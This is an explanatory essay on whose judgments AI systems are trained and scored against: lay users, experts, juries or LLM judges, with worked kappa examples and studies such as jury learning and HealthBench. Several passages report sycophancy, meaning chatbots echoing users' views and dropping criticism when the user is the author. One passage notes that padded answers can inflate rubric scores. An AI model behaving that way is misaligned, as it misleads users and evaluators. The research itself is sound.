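# When AI Judgments Should Match Those of Users and When They Should Not

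## What user agreement means

A model judgment is a verdict, label, score or selection of main points that an AI system produces about some content. For example, a moderation classifier labels a comment as abusive or not, a chatbot explains a scan report to a patient, and a fact-checking tool rates a claim as true or false. The target is the standard that developers train such a system towards or score it against. One common target is the judgment of lay users, people who use the output and have no professional training in its subject. Another is the expert verdict, the judgment of a qualified person or panel, which is evidence of the correct answer but can be wrong.

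A text can be easy for users to read and still mislead them with a single phrase. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote 60 scan reports in plain language, each in a short and a full-length version. Three members of the public gave the original reports a median readability score of about 1.7 out of 5, and both kinds of rewrite 4.3. Radiologists mostly liked the rewrites too, but one objected to a report on a patient whose bowel cancer had spread, because the rewrite called the secondary tumours "lung cancer spots". A patient could easily conclude that they had lung cancer, a different disease.

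A patient might find that rewrite clear even though a radiologist finds it misleading, so its score depends on whose judgment counts. The study doesn't show whether patients would have caught the problem themselves, because its public readers saw only 20 of the 60 reports, all of which radiologists had already rated highly for factual correctness. The pattern also appeared in a larger Italian study, *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), in which patients preferred the AI version in 63% of comparisons, while physicians marked about one in ten AI versions as potentially misleading.

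### How a target gets into a system

Developers set a model's target through labels. They collect examples, say 10,000 comments, and pay people to mark each one as abusive or acceptable. Several people usually mark the same comment, and a rule then reduces their answers to one label. A common rule, which *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes as "majority wins", keeps the most frequent label and discards the rest. The remaining label becomes the ground truth, meaning the label that developers treat as correct, whatever its source. Developers train the model to reproduce these labels, or hold some back and count how often the model's output matches them.

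"Ground truth" is too strong a term for labels made by combining people's answers. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski takes an example from GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions for researchers. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people tagged it and gave five different answers. Two of the answers included approval, and no other emotion appeared more than once. The researchers kept only emotions chosen by at least two people, so they labeled the comment approval, although three of the five people had not chosen it. A model that the researchers trained on labels of this kind predicted them better than 87% of the human taggers did. Kucharski argues that the model had, at best, learned the rule for combining answers.

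Developers choose whose judgments a model should match and how to combine them. They can have the model copy one named expert, aim for a consensus, or predict the full range of human answers and how common each is. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a methods guide, recommends a single careful annotator where the answer is objective, several raters where it is subjective, and domain experts for specialised topics. The training procedure is the same in every case, but a model trained on patients' labels for clarity learns to write summaries that patients find clear, while one trained on radiologists' labels for accuracy learns to write summaries that radiologists judge accurate.

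### Three things that go by the name of agreement

Suppose a man comments under a local news story, "If they won't learn the language, they should go back where they came from." A system can "agree with users" in three different ways about whether the comment is abusive.

Population agreement is a match between a model's judgment and the judgments that a sample of users make independently. For example, a platform might show a comment to 100 users separately, without telling them what any model had concluded, and 70 might call it abusive. A classifier that outputs "abusive" matches the majority, and one that outputs a 70% probability that the comment is abusive matches the share of users who called it that.

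The man then asks a chatbot whether his comment was abusive. The chatbot says it was, and he clicks the thumbs-down button. Approval means a user's favourable rating of an output after seeing it. The chatbot lost the man's approval by giving the same verdict that 70 of the 100 users reached on their own.

Finally, the man might start by saying he sees nothing abusive in the comment, and the chatbot might agree. His neighbour might then paste in the same comment and call it plainly abusive, and the chatbot might agree again. The chatbot is echoing, which means giving users back the views they have expressed. A developer can detect echoing without knowing the right answer by reversing the user's stated view and checking whether the chatbot's verdict reverses too.

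A chatbot that echoes each user could agree with all 100 panel members, whereas any fixed verdict on the comment can match the views of at most 70. A developer who measures "agreement with users" without specifying which kind would therefore give the highest score to a system with no stable verdict.

Approval and echoing are more closely related, but more echoing does not always raise approval detectably. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions and had about 400 people each use one version. On a benchmark of users' stated opinions, the ordinary model sided with the user 71.7% of the time. Telling it to put accuracy first cut this to 54.8%, and telling it to put agreement first raised it to 89.5%. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the agreement-first version's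 ratings were not significantly better than the ordinary model's, at least among people debating a four-day week or polishing an email.

A moderation classifier of the kind above receives only the comment. It isn't given the comment's author's own opinion of it, so it cannot adjust its verdict to suit them, even if its only target is popular opinion. A chatbot often does receive the user's opinion, in the question or earlier in the conversation, and the same user may then rate the reply.

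That difference seems to matter a lot. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each post to seven language models twice, first as an unnamed narrator's account and then as a message from the user. Depending on the model, 27.7% to 46.3% of the critical verdicts from the first round disappeared in the second. Changes in the other direction were rare. Part of the gap may exist because the first prompt asked for comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post. But Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a similar effect with arguments. Models endorsed a counterargument more readily when a user sent it as a follow-up than when they received both positions side by side.

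### How much do the raters agree with each other?

Before matching a model to a panel of raters, it helps to know whether the panel shares a common view. Inter-rater agreement measures how often raters give the same label. The obvious measure, the percentage of items that raters label the same way, overstates their agreement whenever one label is much more common than the other.

Take two moderators who each review the same 100 posts. Each removes 10, and they have 5 removals in common.

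| | Second moderator removes | Second moderator keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator removes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First moderator keeps | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%. That sounds excellent until one asks what two people would manage by removing 10 posts each at random. Both would remove a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

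κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A third moderator who never removes anything also agrees with the first on 90 posts out of 100, but the agreement expected by chance is now 90% as well, so kappa is 0. A classifier that removes nothing would get the same 90% "accuracy" against either of the first two moderators.

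The same thing happens in real data. Kraus and Kroll compared two classifiers that flag controversial questions. Their counts imply 87% raw agreement, but kappa was only 0.09. In four studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisited with new human coders, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85%, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic for any number of raters, was below 0.45.

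Kappa is undefined when both raters keep every post, because the formula then divides by zero, a case that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through. It is also unstable when the label of interest is rare. If our two moderators had shared 6 removals instead of 5, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56. Traditional rules of thumb treat a value under 0.4 as poor and one above 0.6 as substantial, but *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) argues against using any such number as a pass mark. It recommends that researchers look instead at where the raters disagreed and why.

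Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the raters are consistent. Suppose neither moderator knows that a certain harmless-looking phrase is code for an ethnic slur. Both keep every post that contains it, so they agree perfectly but are wrong every time. Thomas and colleagues give a classroom example. If annotators define student engagement as raising a hand, they can label it with near-perfect agreement and miss every quiet student who is paying attention. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who worked so hard on agreement in rating television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Finding such errors requires checking the labels against something other than the same raters' agreement.

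### Sycophancy, preference training and LLM judges

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user when the evidence or the situation calls for correction or qualification. Definitions vary in breadth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) restrict their formal analysis to agreement with a false belief. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires no factual error, only that affirming the user displaces independent judgment or proper correction; warmth and honest agreement do not qualify. Under both definitions, agreement is sycophantic only when the user's view needed correcting, so measuring sycophancy requires ground truth about the user's claim, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. If a chatbot tells the man that his comment was fine, one cannot call the reply sycophantic without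 first deciding what makes a comment abusive.

Preference training means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard version the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%. The developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

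Whose preferences are recorded depends on the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare one dataset in which real users vote on answers with another in which paid workers choose as if they had written the request. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used approval more directly, by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT to its training signals. If raters tend to favour answers that affirm them, training can amplify that tendency.

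An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models, typically because human raters are too slow or expensive for the volume. Its ratings still need a standard to be checked against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three human labellers, and it matched on 275 of 299 items, or 92%. The three labellers had co-written the paper and had first discussed the cases where they disagreed. This is a sensible check, but it still holds the judge to the standard of three particular people.

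### Three views of the target

One view is that the model should match its users. Kraus and Kroll, who sort tasks by subjectivity, defend this view for tasks where users need to agree with the decision, such as detecting toxic language or picking out the main points of a text. A second view is that the model should match experts, because lay users cannot be the standard for things they are not equipped to assess. A third view is that the judgment should be divided. For example, patients might decide whether a scan summary is clear, and radiologists whether it is accurate.

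Much of the dispute depends on whether there is a fact apart from what users think. Where a tumour began is a fact whatever readers believe. It is much less obvious that a comment has a degree of abusiveness apart from how people take it. Even where there is a fact, users may not be able to check it. The reader of "lung cancer spots" has only the summary, so they can't see the mistake. Some who favour matching users would therefore aim for informed agreement, meaning agreement with the judgment users would reach if they had the relevant facts, explanations and time.

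Combining many people's judgments may help if their individual errors cancel out. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech, and an independent expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers. The workers agreed only moderately with one another (average pairwise kappa 0.47), but their majority label agreed more closely with the expert's (kappa 0.73). This is one expert and one small sample, but majority voting evidently removed a good deal of individual noise. It would not correct a mistake that everyone shares, as could happen if a hundred patients all misread the same phrase in the same way.

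The right to decide does not always depend on expertise. Members of a forum may have a claim to set its rules even if a specialist would set better ones. Patients have the right to decide how much to read about their cancer, although their opinion does not determine where it started. One public reader at the Royal Marsden expected to want the full report, and expected their husband to read the summary.

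When developers train a model on agreement with users, the model changes in whatever way raises its agreement score. Better judgment is only one way to raise that score. A survey of user opinion, by contrast, changes neither the opinions nor the model.

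## The case for matching users

Kraus and Kroll, researchers at Cisco, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, developers should train and test the model on judgments from a sample of the people who will use it. They want the model to agree with users as a population, so it can't raise its score by flattering any individual user.

"Toxic" is an ordinary word, so if nearly everyone in a forum reads a remark as friendly teasing, it is hard to say that a classifier that removes it has detected toxicity. A coded slur that the forum doesn't recognise is an exception, which the idea of informed agreement is meant to handle. Matching users also makes sense because they have to live with the filter. Finally, a model trained on human labels always copies someone's judgments. If developers don't choose whose, it copies those of whichever crowd workers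 took the job, and if the labels are combined by majority vote, it copies those of the largest group among them.

Experts may also disagree about the right judgment. Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, asked five people with professional or research experience of moderation whether each of 225 comments from online debates needed a moderator to step in. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04). They did share a reluctance to intervene, generally flagging under 30% of the comments, while some lay raters flagged up to 90%. Moderation here included steering a discussion and improving its quality, which leaves more room for judgment than spotting abuse does. Still, a developer who wanted an AI to follow expert judgment on these comments would have had to choose which expert to follow.

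### Which tasks belong to users

Kraus and Kroll do not think users should decide everything. They use Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's 1999 scale, which sorts labelling tasks by how much of their own judgment labellers must use. Manifest content, at one end, is something anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document. Latent pattern content, in the middle, takes some interpretation, but guidelines can define it well. An example is deciding what an image shows, though people will reasonably differ over an ambiguous one. Latent projective content, at the other end, requires labellers to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when deciding whether a remark is sexist.

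Developers can use the scale to decide what to do when labellers disagree. If two people count different numbers of Susans, at least one has miscounted. Kraus and Kroll call this noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides the true label, and the remedy is to find the mistake. But when two people disagree about whether a joke is sexist, there may be no mistake. Kraus and Kroll call that disagreement signal and want developers to keep it. They would compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, not only the most common one.

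Subjective tasks also produce noise, because people get tired or misread the instructions. Kraus and Kroll therefore recommend short tasks, practice rounds and a small pilot in which researchers look at the disagreements and ask whether a clearer instruction would remove them. The sample should resemble the users in the traits likely to affect the answers, and it should be larger where researchers expect more disagreement.

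Kraus and Kroll also warn against clarifying too much. They draw this lesson from the study of television violence that grouped a home-video show with a crime series. Its coders agreed with one another, but their scheme no longer measured what viewers mean by violence. Kraus and Kroll would let labellers rely on the everyday concept, which most people recognise though few could define it. They cite no poll of viewers, so they are assuming that viewers would have rejected the classification, but the assumption is fairly safe.

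### A survey to choose between two filters

Kraus and Kroll's case study is weaker than their argument. A large American technology company had two candidate filters for a question-answering assistant, both meant to block questions that might draw an inappropriate, biased or unprofessional answer in a business setting. Kraus and Kroll ran both filters on 7,795 questions from PRISM, a public dataset that includes many questions about values and controversial subjects.

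| | Strict filter flags | Strict filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter flags | 64 | 23 |
| Lenient filter passes | 988 | 6,720 |

The lenient filter flagged 1.1% of the questions and the strict one 13.5%, so they would agree on nearly 86% by chance alone. Their kappa was therefore only 0.09, despite 87% raw agreement.

To choose between the filters, Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, to judge 50 questions on which the filters disagreed. To resemble the assistant's users, participants had to be fluent English speakers with an undergraduate degree, living in one of six English-speaking countries. Six failed an attention check. The other 80 judged ten questions each, which gave about 16 judgments per question. They answered yes (scored 1), maybe (2) or no (3) to whether each question required a subjective or value-based response. Most questions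 had average scores on the "yes" side, with a peak around 1.4 and a smaller cluster around 2.6. Agreement among participants was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). Kraus and Kroll concluded that the participants judged conservatively, and chose the strict filter.

The survey asked whether a question calls for a value judgment, which doesn't settle whether an assistant should refuse to answer it. Almost anyone would say that "Should I forgive my brother?" needs a value-based answer, but many of them would still want the assistant to try. Kraus and Kroll say that they want to avoid blocking legitimate questions, but they did not ask the participants which questions were legitimate. A company may have good reasons to keep its assistant away from all questions about values, but then the company has set the standard and the participants have only helped to apply it.

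All 50 questions were ones that only the strict filter had flagged. This is defensible for comparing the two filters, since the choice between them matters only where they disagree, and in 988 of the 1,011 disagreements only the strict filter flagged the question. But it can't show that the strict filter is any good. That filter passed 6,743 questions from a dataset with plenty of value-laden material, and if participants would have said "yes" just as often about those, its flags were close to arbitrary.

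The alpha of 0.21 may be so low partly because the answers leaned heavily towards "yes", since lopsided labels depress such statistics. Even so, the participants had no single view for a filter to match. An average of 2 can come from sixteen people who all answered "maybe", or from eight who said yes and eight who said no. Kraus and Kroll themselves treat that difference as signal, yet they averaged it away. A filter has to block or pass each question, so they needed a rule for turning sixteen answers into one. But they couldn't learn from the survey whether to block a question when half the users object to it, or a quarter.

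None of this refutes the argument for matching users, but it shows how easily a developer can survey people on a related question instead of the one they need answered.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators report their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They consider neither superior. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a platform that wants to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticise the many datasets that neither record opinions faithfully nor apply one rule consistently.

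They illustrated the difference with 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators, whom they split at random into three groups of 20. Each annotator labelled all 200 posts as hateful or not.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
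| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition had no measurable effect. Annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the people who had been free to use theirs. Detailed guidelines produced high agreement.

A model trained on labels from annotators who followed guidelines would consistently match the views of whoever wrote the guidelines, so a high score on those labels would not show that it matches users. Only labels that record annotators' own opinions could show that, and they have the same problems as any opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item, far more than most datasets have. It is also hard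 to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

### From majority votes to juries

If labels are opinions, it makes little sense to throw away the minority's. Perspectivism is an approach in language research that keeps each annotator's label and builds models that account for the differences. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces its development through more than 110 works. An influential method from 1979 assumed that each item had one hidden true label and treated disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. Later models gave each annotator a separate predictor. More recent ones place annotators in a shared mathematical space, where people with similar labelling habits are close together and the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

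Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time, and they caution that recorded disagreement may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as differences of perspective. They also point out that someone has to make a value judgment about which perspectives to preserve.

A platform still has to remove a comment or leave it up. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that whoever runs the classifier should openly choose whose judgments it follows. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also gave their gender, race, political affiliation and other details.

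The system first learns to predict how each of those people would rate a comment that none of them has seen. It works much like a film recommender, combining numerical representations of the text, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to. For someone who has rated only 20 comments, it can therefore also use ratings from people with similar tastes.

Next, a developer or moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors and eight of any race. The system draws people from the dataset who fit, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve ratings. Any one jury could be unusual, so in the evaluation the system drew 100 juries with the same makeup and took the median of their averages. A median of 1 or more counted as toxic.

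How jury seats are divided between groups can decide the outcome, even when each juror's predicted rating stays the same. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.4 for every juror from one group and 1.8 for every juror from another. With six jurors from each group, the average is 1.1 and the comment is classified as toxic. With eight from the first group and four from the second, the average is (8 × 0.4 + 4 × 1.8) / 12 ≈ 0.87, and the comment stays up.

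Gordon and colleagues found that their model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, against 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from including individual identities.

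They then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries matching the dataset's mix of raters would have had, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments. Most of these differences were on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual. The comparison changed both the makeup of the jury and the model, since the jury system used a different and more accurate one, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with the dataset's original mix of raters.

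Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't settle who should pick the jury, and that a person who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They want organisations to publish their juries so that users can object to them, which might also make the verdicts easier to accept. The jurors never deliberate, and the system needs only their past ratings.

### Can a model predict the people it stands for?

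Jury learning depends on predicting individual people's judgments, and later work has tested how well systems can do this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports on a competition to predict both the spread of labels and each annotator's own label. One of its four datasets asked whether online replies in nine languages were ironic. Always guessing the most common answer gave the wrong label for an individual 31.6% of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and it was the only one to do significantly better than that guess. Results were better on some of the other datasets. The winning team found that examples of a person's past labels helped a great deal and demographic details hardly helped, although a few teams with smaller models did benefit from demographics. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the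 competition did not test predictions for users a system has never met.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, help to explain why demographics do so little. In three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings, no single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. They treat each person's label as the sum of a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and a leftover part peculiar to the person. If the leftover part has variance σ², then a prediction of the average label of n people has an expected squared error of

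(error in the model's estimate) + σ²/n

With σ² = 0.2, the second term is 0.2 for one person and 0.002 for a hundred. Improving the demographic part cannot reduce that term, which outweighs any gain for a single person but has little effect for a hundred. The results fit this account. Adding demographic profiles and asking language models to reason about them left accuracy on individuals almost unchanged (0.587 before, 0.588 after), but cut the squared error on whole populations from 0.191 to 0.128.

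A model has a reasonable chance of estimating what share of users will object to a comment, even when it predicts individual users' reactions poorly. This supports the plain form of the view that AI judgments should match those of users.

Models that predict individual people's judgments may represent dissenters poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with the others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of its maximum possible value. Having more labels from a person made no detectable difference. The study did not test jury learning, and it deliberately left out demographics. But jury learning also draws on similar raters to predict a person's judgments, and a model that relies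 on the majority view when it is uncertain will tend to predict that unusual people are closer to the majority than they are. A dissenter could therefore be included on the jury but be predicted to vote with the majority.

A cheaper method is to tell a language model whose view to take. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Naming a group moved the models' ratings closer to the real ones for majority groups and further from them for minority groups, especially on offensiveness. In one example, a comment mocks old "pseudo-religious" men for legislating about women's bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not at all offensive, one chose the middle of the scale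 and one chose the top. A Llama model told to answer as a woman assigned an 84% probability to "not at all offensive". Four raters are very few, but the model's answer looks like a stereotype of what women think.

Some recent "juries" don't include people, even indirectly. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the jurors are language models that argue a case before another model gives the verdict. That may be a good way to catch errors, but the verdict isn't evidence of what users believe.

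### Who decides what kind of task it is?

The argument so far assumes that users should settle the task. Kraus and Kroll leave it to the researcher to decide whether that is so, using the pilot study as a guide. If clearer instructions remove the disagreement, it was noise, but if it persists because people are consulting their own beliefs, the task is subjective.

The hate speech experiment shows why the pilot test doesn't work. On the same 200 posts, Röttger and colleagues got a kappa of 0.20 with short guidelines and 0.78 with long ones. The test would therefore classify hate speech as a matter of personal belief in the first case and a well-defined pattern in the second.

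The amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to whether a question is subjective. People can agree closely about a subjective matter, as Kraus and Kroll show with the example of a classifier that separates evaluative religious speech from factual statements. They expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a claim about the most peaceful religions coming from India is evaluative, even though they place the second sentence at the most subjective end of their scale. Disagreement can also arise over facts. Two radiologists, for example, might disagree about a faint shadow on a scan.

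Many tasks are only partly subjective. Kraus and Kroll list what makes a good meeting summary as a subjective question, and it partly is, since readers differ in how much detail they want. But an employee who missed the meeting can't tell that the summary leaves out the decision to close their department. They might rate it highly, just as a patient might give a high rating to a clear but mistaken account of a scan.

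Kraus and Kroll reply that a labelling scheme has gone wrong when it loses touch with what the relevant population means, which was the charge against the television study. But pathologists agree with one another about which tumours are malignant using criteria that most of the public has never heard of, and nobody thinks this is a fault. Distance from lay opinion is a fault in a scheme for "violent" but not in one for "malignant", because the general public settles what "violent" means and medical experts settle what "malignant" means. A developer has to know who settles a word's meaning before running the survey. Polling users about that would help only if it were already clear that the question was theirs to answer.

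## The case for matching experts

Doctors at a Stanford hospital switched a patient from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. An AI-written summary of the stay recorded only that the patient had started apixaban. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, count this as a serious error because it hides the earlier treatment and the reason for the change, such as that the first drug might have failed. The patient may well remember the first drug without realising that the next doctor needs to know about it.

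The argument for matching experts is that they are better able to detect such errors. An untrained reader often can't check whether a summary correctly states what the patient took or includes everything professional standards require, yet bears the consequences if it is wrong. If developers train a model on that reader's judgments, errors the reader can't see don't lower the model's score, so training does nothing to remove them.

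Experts also know what tends to happen after people read an answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) quotes a clinical psychologist who called one chatbot answer harmful because it named the likely condition from a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist had seen patients arrive firmly attached to a diagnosis from the internet that might be wrong. A lay user could easily prefer the chatbot's answer because it is definite.

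This argument requires only that experts make fewer mistakes than lay users on the question at hand. It doesn't entitle experts to decide matters such as a forum's rules, where being right may not confer authority.

### How developers turn expertise into a target

The simplest method is a panel vote. Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians read the doctor-written discharge summaries of 30 patients and pick three facts per patient that no good summary should omit. One such fact was that a patient would return the following week for removal of a small skin cancer. Seven physicians then read 60 AI summaries and marked each fact as present or absent, and the majority vote became the label. Facts chosen by experts let developers measure omissions, which are hard to notice in fluent text. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained only 48% of the key facts.

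In adjudication, two experts label every case and a third decides only those on which they disagree, which saves experts' time. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used this method to produce a reference for checking individual physicians.

Votes and adjudication work for short, definite questions. For open-ended answers, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should or should not contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric.

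Each criterion is worth points, which are negative for content the answer should not include. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining which symptoms make the pain urgent, and deducts 6 for suggesting that the user wait and see. An answer that says to call an ambulance but also suggests waiting gets (10 − 6) / 15, or 27%.

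Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the same rubrics to grade Google's AI search summaries, compared GPT-4.1's grades with 6,200 physician grades. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707, a score that combines misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". A perfect grader would score 1, and a coin toss about 0.5. GPT-4.1's score is close to the physicians' agreement with one another, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports as 0.728 on a small subset of HealthBench.

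HealthBench now has four versions. The scores below, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are out of 100.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (tasks for clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench (the original) | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians endorsed) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

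OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the Professional version, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Developers can evidently inflate expert-based scores too, since a padded answer may satisfy every item on a physician's list even if the physician would never give it to a patient.

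OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which flaws in the criteria and grading hide any further improvement in the answers. It recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models.

### Experts and general preference

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often rely on the general preferences of lay users or of an LLM judge. Szymanski and colleagues tested how closely an LLM judge matches experts. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then chose the better answer to each question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists did the same for their own fields, as did ten lay users per field. In a second run, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field.

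| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

In dietetics, the judge differed from lay users 20% of the time and from experts 36% of the time, so lay users and experts must have differed at least 16% of the time. By the same calculation, they differed at least 20% of the time in mental health. A developer who used this judge to choose between models would therefore have been selecting for something closer to lay preferences than to professional judgment, even if no lay users were involved.

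Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge leaned towards lay users because lay people supply most of the data for preference training. They didn't test this, but there is a clue in the written explanations, where GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The psychologists preferred short, simple answers, and one worried that too much information could alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The expert persona made this particular problem worse. The judge agreed with psychologists about which mental health answer was clearer 70% of the time without the persona and 40% with it.

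The numbers are less reliable than they look. The judge's agreement figures in the table are all multiples of 4%, or one question in 25. If the researchers compared the judge with a single group verdict on each question, the persona changed the result by one question per field, and the gap between lay users and experts was four or five questions. The models are also old. The researchers didn't check the experts' choices against anything else, so the study shows that general preference differs from expert preference, but not how often the experts were right.

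### Which expert?

The experts in that study disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the choices, perhaps because choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste. But physicians also disagree about much narrower questions.

Physicians can disagree even on the seemingly simple question of whether a summary mentions a given fact. When Grolleau and colleagues compared each of their seven physicians with the majority of the other six, the average kappa was only 0.67 on one AI system's summaries (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83). A jury of ten language models, voting on the same question, reached 0.81 against the full panel. The comparison favours the jury, because ten votes can average out mistakes that a lone physician can't, and most of the models did worse individually than the jury did. On a second system's summaries, the jury's lead over a single physician shrank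 to 0.02. Still, a developer who hires one physician to check summaries gets noisier labels than one would expect from an expert.

Experts can disagree even when they grade with a detailed rubric. For *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians made 911 judgments about whether answers met particular criteria. Their kappa was 0.51. When the researchers added up the points, the two physicians' scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. Random differences largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but if one physician is consistently more lenient, the average will depend on who did the grading.

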